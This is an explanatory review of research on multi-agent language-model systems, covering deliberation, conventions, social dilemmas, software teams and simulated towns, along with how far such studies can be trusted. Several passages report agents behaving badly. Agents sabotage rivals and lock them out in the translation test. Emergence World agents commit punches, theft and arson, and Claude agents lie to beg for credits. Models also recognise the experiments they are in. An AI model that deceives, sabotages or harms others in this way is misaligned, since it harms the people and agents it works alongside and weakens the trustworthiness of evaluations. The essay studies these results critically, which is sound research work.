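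| Model | Ethics, full | Ethics, tree | Ethics, chain | News, full | News, tree | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 35.3% | 36.0% | 32.2% | 27.6% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 64.8% | 61.9% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 78.3% | 77.2% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 70.2% | 70.9% |

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 72% of critical facts, comes from GPT-4.1 on the news stories. Qwen lost less than half as much. The communication structure made a clear difference for GPT-4.1 but very little for Qwen and Gemini. One reason may be that GPT-4.1 writes more concisely. When Wan and colleagues asked the models to describe 100 news articles briefly, GPT-4.1's descriptions averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

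Agents in the GPT-4.1 groups agreed more with each round, as measured by falling stance entropy, and mentioned fewer facts. These trends don't always occur together, since agents prompted to be stubborn stayed much more divided but kept hardly any more facts.

Mixing models made little difference either. A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen agents kept 59.8% of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with an average of 53% to 56% for the three single-model groups, depending on the structure. Wan and colleagues conclude that mixing slows the loss of facts, but they compare this group with a mix of three GPT versions, which kept 35.7%. Most of that gap could come from including models that write more.

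### Lost facts and unrepeated facts

A person in a meeting may still remember a fact they left out of their last comment, but whether an agent can do so depends on its scaffold. In DelibTrace, the prompt for later rounds contains the agent's own previous post and the posts it has received from others, but not its original list of facts. If none of those posts mentions a fact, the agent has no record of it in the next round and can only guess it.

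An omission therefore becomes a loss one round later. In the first round of discussion, each agent could still see every fact it left out, because the fact was in its own earlier post. By the third round, some facts could no longer be recovered. The agents might still have been able to recall facts that disappeared only in the final posts if asked, because they had just read them.

The instructions also encouraged omissions, because agents had to fit as many facts and details as possible into a single paragraph that also responded to the other participants. The judge, GPT-5, didn't count partial matches, so a post that changed "his passport expired in May 2018" to "his passport has expired" could have counted as a loss. The surviving facts were more general than the missing ones, with average ratings of 2.73 and 2.33 on a five-point scale of abstraction.

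Still, repeated rewriting can't explain most of the loss of facts. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their posts for three rounds without reading anyone else's, they lost 19.2% of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 67.8% in fully connected discussion. The discussing agents had more information to fit into their paragraph, so some of the difference may come from lack of space. To help tell whether agents lost facts or just left them out to save space, a researcher could keep each agent's original facts in its prompt throughout and ask each agent at the end to list every fact it can.

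GPT-5 judged that, in 64.5% of the ethical cases and 58.4% of the news stories, the facts remaining across all of the group's final posts would seriously mislead someone who read nothing else.

It is less clear that they caused wrong judgements. Wan and colleagues used Reddit cases on which people agreed and which a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After discussion, the group's majority was wrong in 19.2% of them. Because the single model had judged every selected case correctly, the group could not do better. The study also had no comparison group that discussed the cases with all the facts available throughout.

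They also argue that the agents drift back to whatever the base model already favoured. The group's final majority matched the answer the model gave on its own in 59% to 76% of cases. But the model had the full description of the case when it answered alone, so both answers may reflect the same evidence. Asking the model the question without the facts would give a better measure of its prior leaning.

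### The AI Council

When a group of agents discusses policy, there is no correct answer to check against, and users may want to see the disagreement rather than resolve it. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) tested whether using different models helps preserve disagreement. In a system called the AI Council, three agents each argue for one policy option, criticise the other two and defend their own. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and rank the options. Each evaluator's prompt assigns it a value, such as security, efficiency or simplicity, and none sees another's ranking.

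One scenario is about how child welfare services should balance keeping families together with keeping children safe. The options are intensive support with frequent home visits, placing children outside the home, and standard practice with large caseloads. The other is about how cities should deal with a housing crisis, and the options are rent control, looser building rules, and public housing.

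Sela ran each scenario 25 times with Mistral-7B in every role and 35 times with seven different models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a total of 120 deliberations. The main measure is first-choice concentration:

*C* = (*v* − *N*/*K*) / (*N* − *N*/*K*)

Here *v* is the number of first-choice votes for the most popular option, *N* is the number of evaluators and *K* is the number of options. With seven evaluators and three options, a unanimous vote gives 100%. The most even split, 3–2–2, gives (3 − 2.33) / (7 − 2.33), or 14.3%.

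| | Child welfare | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 70.9% | 46.0% |
| Seven models | 46.1% | 22.9% |
| Seven models, weighted by coherence | 40.8% | 26.6% |

The largest voting bloc shrank from an average of 5.6 evaluators to 4.5 in the child welfare scenario and from 4.5 to 3.4 in the housing scenario. Intensive family support still won 32 of the 35 mixed-model runs in the child welfare scenario. In the housing scenario, public housing won 23 of the 25 single-model runs, but in the mixed-model runs rent control won 15, public housing 12 and looser building rules 3, with 5 ties.

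The last row of the table comes from giving less weight to evaluators that reasoned poorly from their assigned value. Claude Sonnet 4 read each evaluator's reasoning, without its ranking, and gave it a score from 0 to 1 for how well it reflected that value. The program multiplied the evaluator's votes by this score.

Weighting by quality reduced concentration in the child welfare scenario because several low-scoring evaluators had sided with the majority. It increased concentration in the housing scenario because the two highest-scoring values, efficiency and risk-taking, usually led evaluators to choose looser building rules. It also changed the winning option in 19 of the 35 mixed housing runs. Weighting can therefore reveal or hide disagreement, depending on which side the better-scoring evaluators take.

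### Whether the disagreement was faithful

Sela concludes that using different models reduces artificial consensus. The drop in concentration is large, but there are several possible reasons for it.

The only single-model groups used Mistral-7B, which seems to have strongly favoured certain options. In the mixed runs, one evaluator used Mistral-7B with practicality as its value. It chose intensive family support 94% of the time and public housing 91% of the time, the same options that dominated the Mistral-only runs. A group using only another model might have made much less uniform choices. The agents who argued for the options also changed models between the two kinds of run, so evaluators in the mixed runs read different debates.

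Sela also chose which model played which role. Before the experiment, each model answered policy questions from every value perspective, and Sela gave each role to the model that used the most words typical of that role, such as "safety" and "proven" for security. The mixed groups therefore had both more variety and a deliberate match between model and role. A researcher could separate the two by rotating the models through the roles, as Roytburg and Ippolito did with personas. The matching may not have improved the role-play, since the models with the best keyword scores tended to get the worst coherence scores, though that comparison covers only five values.

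A low concentration doesn't show that evaluators are following their values. Seven evaluators who each picked an option at random would average 28.8%. Replacing the Mistral evaluators' choices in the housing scenario with random ones would thus have produced most of the improvement Sela found. The mixed groups scored even lower, at 22.9%, which suggests that particular evaluators consistently leaned towards different options. But the measure can't show whether those leanings came from their assigned values or from their models.

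At least some of the disagreement came from the models. Three of the seven evaluators had security as their value, and they often behaved differently. The one using Gemma2-9B consistently favoured established methods, with an average coherence of about 0.97. The one using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B often drifted into arguments about performance and averaged about 0.59. Disagreement between these two lowers concentration, although two faithful representatives of the same value should usually agree.

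Sela estimates that both sides were reasoning from their assigned values in 55% of the relevant pairings in the child welfare scenario and 45% in the housing one. About a third of pairings in each scenario were disagreements of this kind. The Mistral-only groups have no coherence scores, so the study can't show whether mixing models made the disagreement more or less faithful.

The cause of the original consensus is also uncertain. The evaluators never saw one another's rankings, so they couldn't have imitated one another, but they may have shared Mistral's preferences or been persuaded by the same arguments. Sela favours persuasion as the explanation for the agreement that remained in the mixed child welfare groups, because describing the options more evenly made no difference. A better test would be to have the evaluators rank the options without reading a debate.

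In earlier versions of the system, small models were easily swayed. Evaluators who read one another's criticisms tended to switch to whichever option nobody had criticised, but when they reviewed only their own reasoning, no votes changed in ten runs.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Sela suggests that mixing models reduces agreement on questions of value but not on questions of fact, where the evidence leads every model to the same answer. The factual half of this claim comes from another team's experiment, which used different models and a different procedure. A proper test would need to give the same groups both kinds of question under the same rules.

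Most policy questions involve both facts and values. Whether frequent home visits make children safer is a question of fact, so agents that share all the evidence should move closer together on it. But agents with different assigned values may reasonably continue to disagree about how much risk is acceptable to keep a family together. If a researcher asks agents only for their favourite option, these two kinds of disagreement are hard to distinguish. Also asking them to estimate the effect of home visits could show whether they disagree about the facts, the values or both.

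The two kinds of question also need different tests. For a factual question, the researcher can compare the group's answer after discussion with a vote taken beforehand and check both against the truth. For a value question, the researcher can keep the model and the debate transcript the same and change only the assigned value. If an evaluator chooses rent control whether its prompt puts security or efficiency first, the assigned value probably doesn't decide its vote.

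## Larger groups and longer runs

Many of the experiments so far used two to seven agents for a few rounds. Companies may deploy hundreds of agents and leave them running for weeks, and small tests can be a poor guide to what happens in those deployments.

Small leanings add up in larger groups. Suppose each agent independently has a 55% chance of preferring option A, and the majority decides. Five agents choose A 59% of the time, 101 agents choose it 84% of the time, and 1,001 agents choose it 99.9% of the time. Longer runs similarly make rare behavior more likely to appear. An agent that breaks a rule once in every 1,000 actions, on average, has a 2% chance of doing so in a test of 20 actions, but a 98% chance over 4,000 actions.

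Because agents react to one another, a chance event on the first day can affect the rest of the run. One theft can start a feud. Once most of a group uses a certain word or file format, the rest do better by adopting it, and it becomes a convention.

### How group size changes a convention

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies conventions with a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the prompt contains no instruction for the whole group to agree.

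The researchers used QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and 11 pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". Each group contained copies of a single model. Calling a model for every move would have been too slow for thousands of agents, but with two words and five encounters, a memory can be in only 1,365 states. So the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in each state, then ran the simulations from those tables. Simulations that called the models directly gave closely matching results.

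Groups didn't simply reproduce their members' preferences. Some magnified a preference, and others developed one that no single agent had. GPT-4o started out neutral between "White" and "African", but its groups settled on "African" more and more reliably as they grew:

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

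Some groups reversed the preference of a single agent. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Differences between models were also hard to predict from single agents. All four models had nearly the same initial leaning between "her" and "his", yet groups of QwQ and Phi converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama on "his".

A reversal is possible because an agent can prefer one word for its first choice and the other for later choices. Suppose an agent picks A 60% of the time when its memory is empty, but picks B 60% of the time when its memory holds an even mix of both words. Two agents may settle immediately on the word they both pick first, which is usually A. In a large group, memories stay mixed for longer, so the later preference for B has time to outweigh the initial preference for A.

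To predict the behaviour of very large groups, Flint and colleagues track the share of agents in each memory state:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents in state *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. The first term represents agents leaving the state and the second represents those arriving. For most models and word pairs, either agreement on the favoured word was the only stable outcome, or agreement on the other word was also stable but large groups always drifted to the favoured one.

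Early luck matters most in small groups, because a word with a slight lead soon fills everyone's memory. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so no single group size is large enough for every test.

The paper calls these effects "misalignment", meaning only that the group's choice departs from its members' initial preferences. The game has two words, no evidence and no conflict of interest, and the models are old. A version in which agents also gave short reasons showed the same growth with group size, though the researchers haven't fully tested it for reversals. They also didn't mix models, so it is unknown which convention a group of GPT-4o and QwQ agents would adopt.

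### Hundreds of agents in social dilemmas

When interests conflict, a larger group can also change the value of cooperating. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* tested groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents in three games of 20 rounds. The agents were small programs, 9,216 in all, rather than language models making a decision each round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies in ordinary language, with instructions to be either selfish or collective, and then translated them into code. Such programs need little computing power to run in large numbers, and a person can read them in advance.

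The three games were:

- a public goods game, in which the program doubles all contributions and divides them equally;
- a collective-risk game, in which everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes;
- a common-pool game, in which players harvest a resource that regrows only if enough of it remains.

In one experiment, 512 simulated users copied the model and attitude of higher earners. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

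| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Selfish share, groups of 4 | Selfish share, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 60% | 89% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 82% | 91% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 44% | 81% |

Some of this decline comes from the rules of the game rather than from the models. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 unit gets back 2/4, or 0.50, in a group of four, but only 2/64, or about 0.03, in a group of 64. The player's net loss is nearly twice as large in the larger group, although the contribution still creates 2 units for the group. A researcher could separate the two effects by raising the multiplier in proportion to group size, so that a contribution always returns the same amount to the player.

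The common-pool game without any copying gives clearer evidence that the strategies themselves matter. Groups made up only of Gemini's collective strategies did well with four players but reached only 50% welfare with 64. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every size. This game's rules depend on the share of players who show restraint, not on their number, so a larger group doesn't by itself make the game harder.

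A strategy can fail in a large group because of its condition for cooperating. Suppose a program cooperates only if everyone else cooperated in the last round, and each of the others cooperates 95% of the time. The condition holds 86% of the time with three partners and 4% with 63. Gemini's collective strategies came close to this rule in the public goods game. In the common-pool game, most strategies seemed to depend on the remaining stock instead, so the cause of Gemini's decline there is uncertain.

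### Software teams of 10 to 80 agents

Agents in a software team can renegotiate and divide up the work, which written strategies don't allow. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents that had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic compared five models, using one model per group.

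An agent on such a project submits its changes as a pull request, and the changes take effect only when someone merges them into the main version. As groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, the share of pull requests that were merged fell steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Groups of 80 opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, and left most of them unmerged, often because the changes conflicted.

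Newer models merged most of their work, but a high merge rate may not mean agents cooperated well. Anthropic also measured how much of each agent's files other agents had written, weighting each file by the agent's own share of it. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored low because their agents mostly kept to their own files, which also avoided conflicts. Only Sonnet 5 combined shared files with a high merge rate.

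Every group produced a bad game. Telling the agents to form teams, assigning them roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference. Anthropic averaged its results over these three prompts and doesn't say how many times it repeated each one, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

Large groups do better when the work divides easily. In another test, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266, while separate agents working on assigned sections found 21 with about a quarter as much computation. About half of the flaws the group found were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. Within the assigned code, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same computation, but only 12 flaws were found by both.

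Copies of one model can also cause trouble by making the same choice at the same time. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. In a test with a shared job queue, agents checked for openings up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. A single agent with this habit would do little harm, so a test of one agent would probably miss the problem.

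The length of a run can affect what a researcher concludes about cooperation. Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same program into three different languages, without telling them about one another. All the models sabotaged their rivals at first. Over four hours, 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out before they all agreed to a truce, so a researcher who stopped at the lockout would have recorded the opposite result.

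### Emergence World

The longest of these simulations ran for 15 days. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents in a simulated town with more than 40 locations, live news and over 120 software tools. The agents could talk, write blogs, and pass laws with 70% support. Each agent constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, which agents could earn by winning their peers' votes, receive as gifts or steal.

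Four worlds each used one model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four. The ten roles and the starting conditions were the same everywhere. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own report, gives these crime totals, which cover punches, thefts and arson:

| World | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 |
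| Gemini | 10 | 683 |
| Grok | 0, all dead within about 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within 7 days | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

The totals are hard to compare because the agents lived for different lengths of time. Gemini's ten agents committed about 4.6 crimes each per day over 15 days. Grok's rate would have been the same if all ten of its agents had lasted four days. GPT-5-mini's total was low, but its agents did little of anything, including what they needed to do to survive. In the mixed world, crime levelled off when seven agents had died, so the plateau is weak evidence that the agents were becoming more restrained.

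Agents in the Claude world had a clean criminal record, but some still lied. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against the record of credits and confirmed 18 cases there of an agent begging for credits while falsely claiming to have none. That was more than in any other world, though agents often told the same lie to several others, and the count includes each repetition.

The Claude agents also cast 98% of their 332 votes in favour of proposals, which the company describes as rubber-stamping. The voting rule may exaggerate their agreement, because a proposal passed automatically once six agents had joined its author, and opponents who had not yet voted were never counted. The 58 proposals received an average of only 5.7 votes each.

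### One reported run per world

Emergence AI ran each of the five conditions "several times" but doesn't give the number. The published figures all come from one run per world, which the company chose as representative. It reports that the general pattern was the same in the other runs but the numbers varied.

One run per world is too few to attribute the differences to the models with confidence. If every world had an even chance of dying out, whatever its model, five single runs would still include at least one survival and one extinction 94% of the time. The company says repeated runs looked alike, which is evidence against pure chance, but nobody can judge how strong that evidence is without the number of runs and their results. Because the ten agents in a world affect one another, they can't be counted as ten separate tests.

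The Grok world shows how an early event might matter. Within hours of the start, one agent punched another, which hit back at once, and threats and a theft followed. The retaliation continued until the population died out. Without the first punch, the feud might have started an hour later or not at all, and only repeated runs could show which.

### The Claude agents in the mixed world

The company claims that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, took up intimidation and theft in the mixed world, and suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence comes from Kade, one of the two Claude agents. On day 10, after a Gemini agent named Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The other Claude agent committed no violations.

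Kade committed no violations in the Claude world, but it took only 1,826 actions there, compared with 4,122 in the mixed world. An agent that broke rules at Kade's mixed-world rate would complete 1,826 actions without a violation about a quarter of the time. The nine other agents in the Claude world also committed no violations, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but none of them had lost a home to arson.

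Retaliating against an arsonist is also different from adopting the arsonist's norms. Kade's conduct would better support the company's interpretation if Kade had robbed agents that hadn't harmed it. A researcher could test this by adding a scripted arsonist to a world of Claude agents. If the Claude agents retaliated too, provocation would explain the change without any influence from other models.

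Another problem with the mixed world is that each role went to only one model. Flora and Mira, both Gemini agents, committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper lists by agent, while the third Gemini agent committed three. Flora's role was to build loyalty or destabilise rivals, so the role may have contributed as much as the model. Rotating the models through the roles would help separate the effects of role and model.

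The reported crime counts are inconsistent. The company's report gives 352 crimes for the mixed world rather than 237, and the paper lists 28 arsons by Flora in one place and 56 in another.

### What critics and defenders can fairly claim

Emergence AI has a commercial interest in these results. Fortune (2026) describes it as an enterprise AI startup, and Verdict reports that it builds autonomous agents and systems for coordinating them. The company concludes that training alone can't reliably constrain agents and that "formally verified safety architectures" must become a foundation of future systems. That conclusion could help sell such systems. This doesn't make it wrong, but the experiment never compared worlds with and without formal verification.

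Critics can also point to the prompt, which told agents that they could restore their "influence" by punching or intimidating others, though it added that violence was criminal. It also urged them to act, and the arson tool's description mentioned characters driven by revenge or chaos. A model might have taken all this as a cue to write a dramatic story. Defenders can reply that every model received the same cues and the Claude agents did not follow them. The difference is real if it holds up in repeated runs, but it may not predict how the same models would behave in routine work such as handling invoices.

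The best argument for long simulations is that some failures can't appear in short ones, because an agent needs time to run out of credits, form a grudge or lose track of its own records. Akkil and colleagues also released their prompts and logs so others can check the counts. They state that the results don't rank the models or show what caused the differences. These simulations are useful for finding behaviour that nobody thought to test, which a researcher can then recreate in a smaller experiment with many runs.

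Press coverage has sometimes made stronger claims. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers think the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. Time can't be the whole explanation, since the Grok agents were fighting within hours.

### Agents on the open internet

In the AI Village, a public project run by the non-profit Sage, agents running on models from different companies each control a computer, talk in a group chat and work on open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity. They deal with real websites and real people, so their failures include practical ones that a simulated town would leave out. But the project is one continuous run whose goals and mix of models change over time, and nobody can repeat a week with one model replaced. It can therefore reveal a problem between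 two models without showing whether the problem would happen again.

On Moltbook, the social network from which Roytburg and Ippolito took their personas, it is hard to tell whether a post reflects the agent's behaviour or its owner's, because people set up the agents and can tell them what to write. If an agent announces a new religion, the public post doesn't show whether it developed the idea in conversation with other agents, followed a persona its owner wrote, or copied a sentence its owner supplied.

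The timing of a post can partly indicate whether a person prompted it. If an agent's software wakes it every four hours, a post that appears between those times may come from a person's prompt. A post that appears on schedule is weaker evidence that the agent acted on its own, because the owner could have changed its instructions the day before. To be sure, a researcher would need the owner's instructions and the full record of what the agent read before it posted.

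Roytburg and Ippolito avoided part of this problem by moving the personas into a closed simulation, where no owner could intervene. The old posts in the personas' prompts may still have contained human writing, but each persona's prompt had the same posts whichever model it ran on, so that writing wouldn't by itself explain the differences between models.

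## How far the results can be trusted

Moving agents into a closed simulation keeps their owners from interfering, but the result can still come from something the researcher didn't mean to test, such as the layout of a prompt or a quirk of the judge. Some of these problems affect every study of AI agents, while others matter mainly when the agents stand in for people.

### The wording of the prompt

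In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They gave each copy the persona of a strategic player that aimed to maximise its payoff. They wrote this persona as a paragraph, as bullet points and as a table, and ran each version 30 times. Copies given the bullet points cooperated 76 percentage points less often than copies given the paragraph.

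The same team got nearly the same result in an October follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), where cooperation fell from 98.2% to 23.0%. They also changed how the prompt described the game and how it presented the record of earlier rounds. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
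|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Form of the memory record | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The form of the memory record made a statistically significant difference only for GPT-5.2. Gemini's 13.8-point difference could be due to chance, as could its 9.0-point difference between descriptions of the game. One description adds a moral judgement by calling the two moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", so a change in behaviour there is easier to defend than a change across the three personas, which were supposed to mean the same thing.

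GPT-5.2 was just as sensitive to whether it was given the table or the paragraph when its partner was scripted to always cooperate. Agents with the table earned 2 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. Cooperating with such a partner earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the largest possible gap is 2 points. The agents with the paragraph must therefore have cooperated in almost every round, and the agents with the table in almost none.

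Wording often has a larger effect when agents interact. For GPT-5.2, switching from the paragraph to bullet points changed cooperation by an average of 27 points against four scripted opponents, but by 75 points when two copies played each other. One likely reason is that each copy reacts to the other's defections, whereas three of the four scripted opponents never react. The effect was also larger in pairs for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek. Testing one agent alone therefore doesn't show how much the wording will matter in a group.

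To organise such checks, Ye and colleagues propose a taxonomy called TRAILS, which sorts design choices into three levels:

- The agent level covers the base model, persona, reasoning and memory.
- The interaction level covers who acts when, what they can see and how anyone intervenes.
- The system level covers the network, the platform's rules, and the size and make-up of the population.

A separate list covers changes only to how the scenario is presented, such as the order of the instructions. Nobody can vary everything, so the researchers advise starting with the choices most likely to have produced the claimed result. They also ask for more checks on claims about causes or policy than on exploratory claims.

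When a result changes with the simulation's setup, how to interpret it depends on the claim. If bullet points can remove cooperation, the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate is "implementation-sensitive". In a second simulation, 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation used a social network. Agents on the same side accounted for 46.2% of interactions when the network only slightly favoured links between like-minded agents, and 54.2% when it favoured them somewhat more. Real networks also differ in this way, so the claim that the agents form echo chambers is "scope-limited", meaning it holds for some networks.

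The audits themselves need repeating. In May, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five significantly increased clustering by opinion, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In October, how often agents were active had a significant effect, but the number of posts did not. The May paper didn't correct its p-values for the number of tests, so some of its smaller effects may have been chance. A change that had no significant effect in 30 runs may still matter.

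A researcher who can do 120 runs will usually learn more from testing six prompt wordings 20 times each than from testing one wording 120 times, provided they fix the wordings before seeing any results. The wordings should include different stated goals, because these had a large effect in the collective-risk game. A company testing its own agents has an easier job because it can use the exact prompt it plans to deploy.

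### Agents in one run are not independent

Suppose a researcher runs a scenario 10 times with 10 agents each and counts how many of the 100 agents cooperate. The agents in a run see one another's moves, so one early defection can spread through a whole group. The 100 choices then contain less information than 100 separate experiments would. The usual correction has the same form as Kohli's formula for overlapping votes:

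*n*_eff = *m* × *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of runs, *k* is the number of agents in each run, and ρ, which replaces Kohli's φ, is the correlation between the choices of agents in the same run. With a correlation of 0.5, the 100 agents carry as much information as about 18 independent agents, since 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18.

| Runs | Agents per run | Agents in total | Equivalent independent agents |
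|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |

Adding agents to each run barely helps. With this correlation, ten runs can never provide more information than 20 independent agents, however many agents each run has.

Ignoring the correlation can create false findings. Suppose two designs cooperate equally often. A researcher runs each 10 times and compares the two sets of 100 agents as if every agent were independent. A test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time will then give one about 40% of the time.

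The simplest remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as its cooperation rate, and compare the runs. Ye and colleagues do this, and so does Andric (2026) in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, a study of negotiating agents with 15 runs for each combination of model, scenario and memory. In many of these combinations, all 15 runs ended without agreement. When all *n* runs end the same way, the lower end of a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate of that outcome is *n* / (*n* + 3.84). For 15 runs this is about 80%, so the true rate of agreement could still be as high as 20%.

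### Errors by language-model judges

Many of these studies use a language model to score what the agents wrote. DelibTrace used GPT-5 to judge which facts had survived the discussions, and the AI Council study used Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the evaluators. A language model can read thousands of messages, but its scoring errors become part of the results.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how large these errors can be. For a version revised in September 2026, the researchers asked six models whether the prompts in published simulations steered the agents too strongly. GPT-5.6 passed 28.0% of the simulations and Gemini 3.7 passed 73.1%, so the choice of judge alone could have changed the conclusion.

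The researchers compared the judges with human verdicts on 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a judge and a person each answer yes half the time, they will agree on 50% of cases by chance. If they agree on 75%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.25 / 0.5, or 0.5. The six judges scored between 0.24 and 0.61, with an average of 0.49. Each score is rough because there were only 33 cases. The judges also shared a systematic error that averaging their judgments won't remove. They often classified an assigned personality as excessive steering, whereas the human experts considered it necessary for a varied population.

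Errors distort a comparison most when they differ between the designs. Suppose agents of designs A and B each make a threat in 20% of their messages, and a judge catches 80% of the threats. It also wrongly flags 5% of A's harmless messages and 20% of B's, perhaps because B writes more bluntly. The judge will then report threats in 20% of A's messages and 32% of B's, and more runs will make this false difference look more certain.

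A person should therefore check the judge's decisions on a random sample of each design's output, without knowing which design produced it, and the researcher should report the judge's errors separately for each design. It also helps to have agents record important choices in a form a program can count. Andric's negotiators had to label every turn as supporting, opposing, conceding, countering or leaving, and a fixed rule turned the labels into an outcome. An independent version of the rule matched the original's outcome on each of the 495 runs in the main comparison.

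A fixed rule is consistent but can measure the wrong thing. If two agents converge on the same proposal but label each turn a counteroffer, the program records no agreement. Andric read the closing turns of all 15 runs in the most ambiguous group and found a rejected core demand in each.

### Agents that recognise the experiment

People sometimes behave differently when they guess what an experiment is about. A language model may have been trained on hundreds of papers about the same experiment, so it can reproduce the behavior those papers describe.

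Zhou and colleagues treat this as one of six requirements for a valid simulation, abbreviated PIMMUR. They reviewed 576 simulations from 350 papers and found that 91.1% failed at least one requirement. They wrote the requirements mainly for claims about people, so the last column of the table adapts them to studies of AI agents.

| Requirement | Meaning | Simulations that meet it | In a study of AI agents |
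|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have varied backgrounds | 85.4% | Match the variety of the deployed agents |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to summary figures | 92.6% | Necessary |
| Memory | Agents keep and update a lasting record | 83.5% | Match the deployed agents' memory |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't call for the behaviour under study | 46.7% | Necessary, unless the deployed prompt calls for it too |
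| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% | Necessary |
| Realism | The comparison uses data about real people, not only a theory | 36.1% | Unnecessary |

Minimal control changed the results of a fake news simulation. The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, and on average 56.1% of them ended up believing the news. When Zhou and colleagues deleted that instruction, the figure fell to 32.8%.

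To test whether models are unaware of a simulation's goal, six recent models were given the instructions from the simulations and asked to infer the goal. They were right 65.2% of the time, but the rate varied greatly with the subject.

| Subject of the simulation | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Public goods and shared resources | 91% |
| Cooperation, reciprocity and trust | 77% |
| Negotiation | 54% |
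| Group deliberation and collective choice | 44% |
| Open-ended agent societies | 25% |

The games with the clearest payoffs are the easiest for models to recognise, which complicates research on cooperation. But a model that can identify an experiment's purpose when asked may not do so during play, and even if it does, it may still act the same way.

The best evidence that recognising a theory affects agents' behaviour comes from a simulation of friendship. According to a theory in social psychology, groups of three tend towards balanced patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. When the prompt listed everyone's relationships, all the tested models recognised the theory. Agents often cited it in their reasoning, and 60.7% of the relationships ended up balanced. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, only 34.4% ended up balanced. But the second version was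 also harder, so some of the drop may come from agents misjudging who was friends with whom.

When the researchers redesigned five published experiments, some of the reported effects disappeared. But in one experiment, about how social networks grow, the new version produced much the same pattern as the original.

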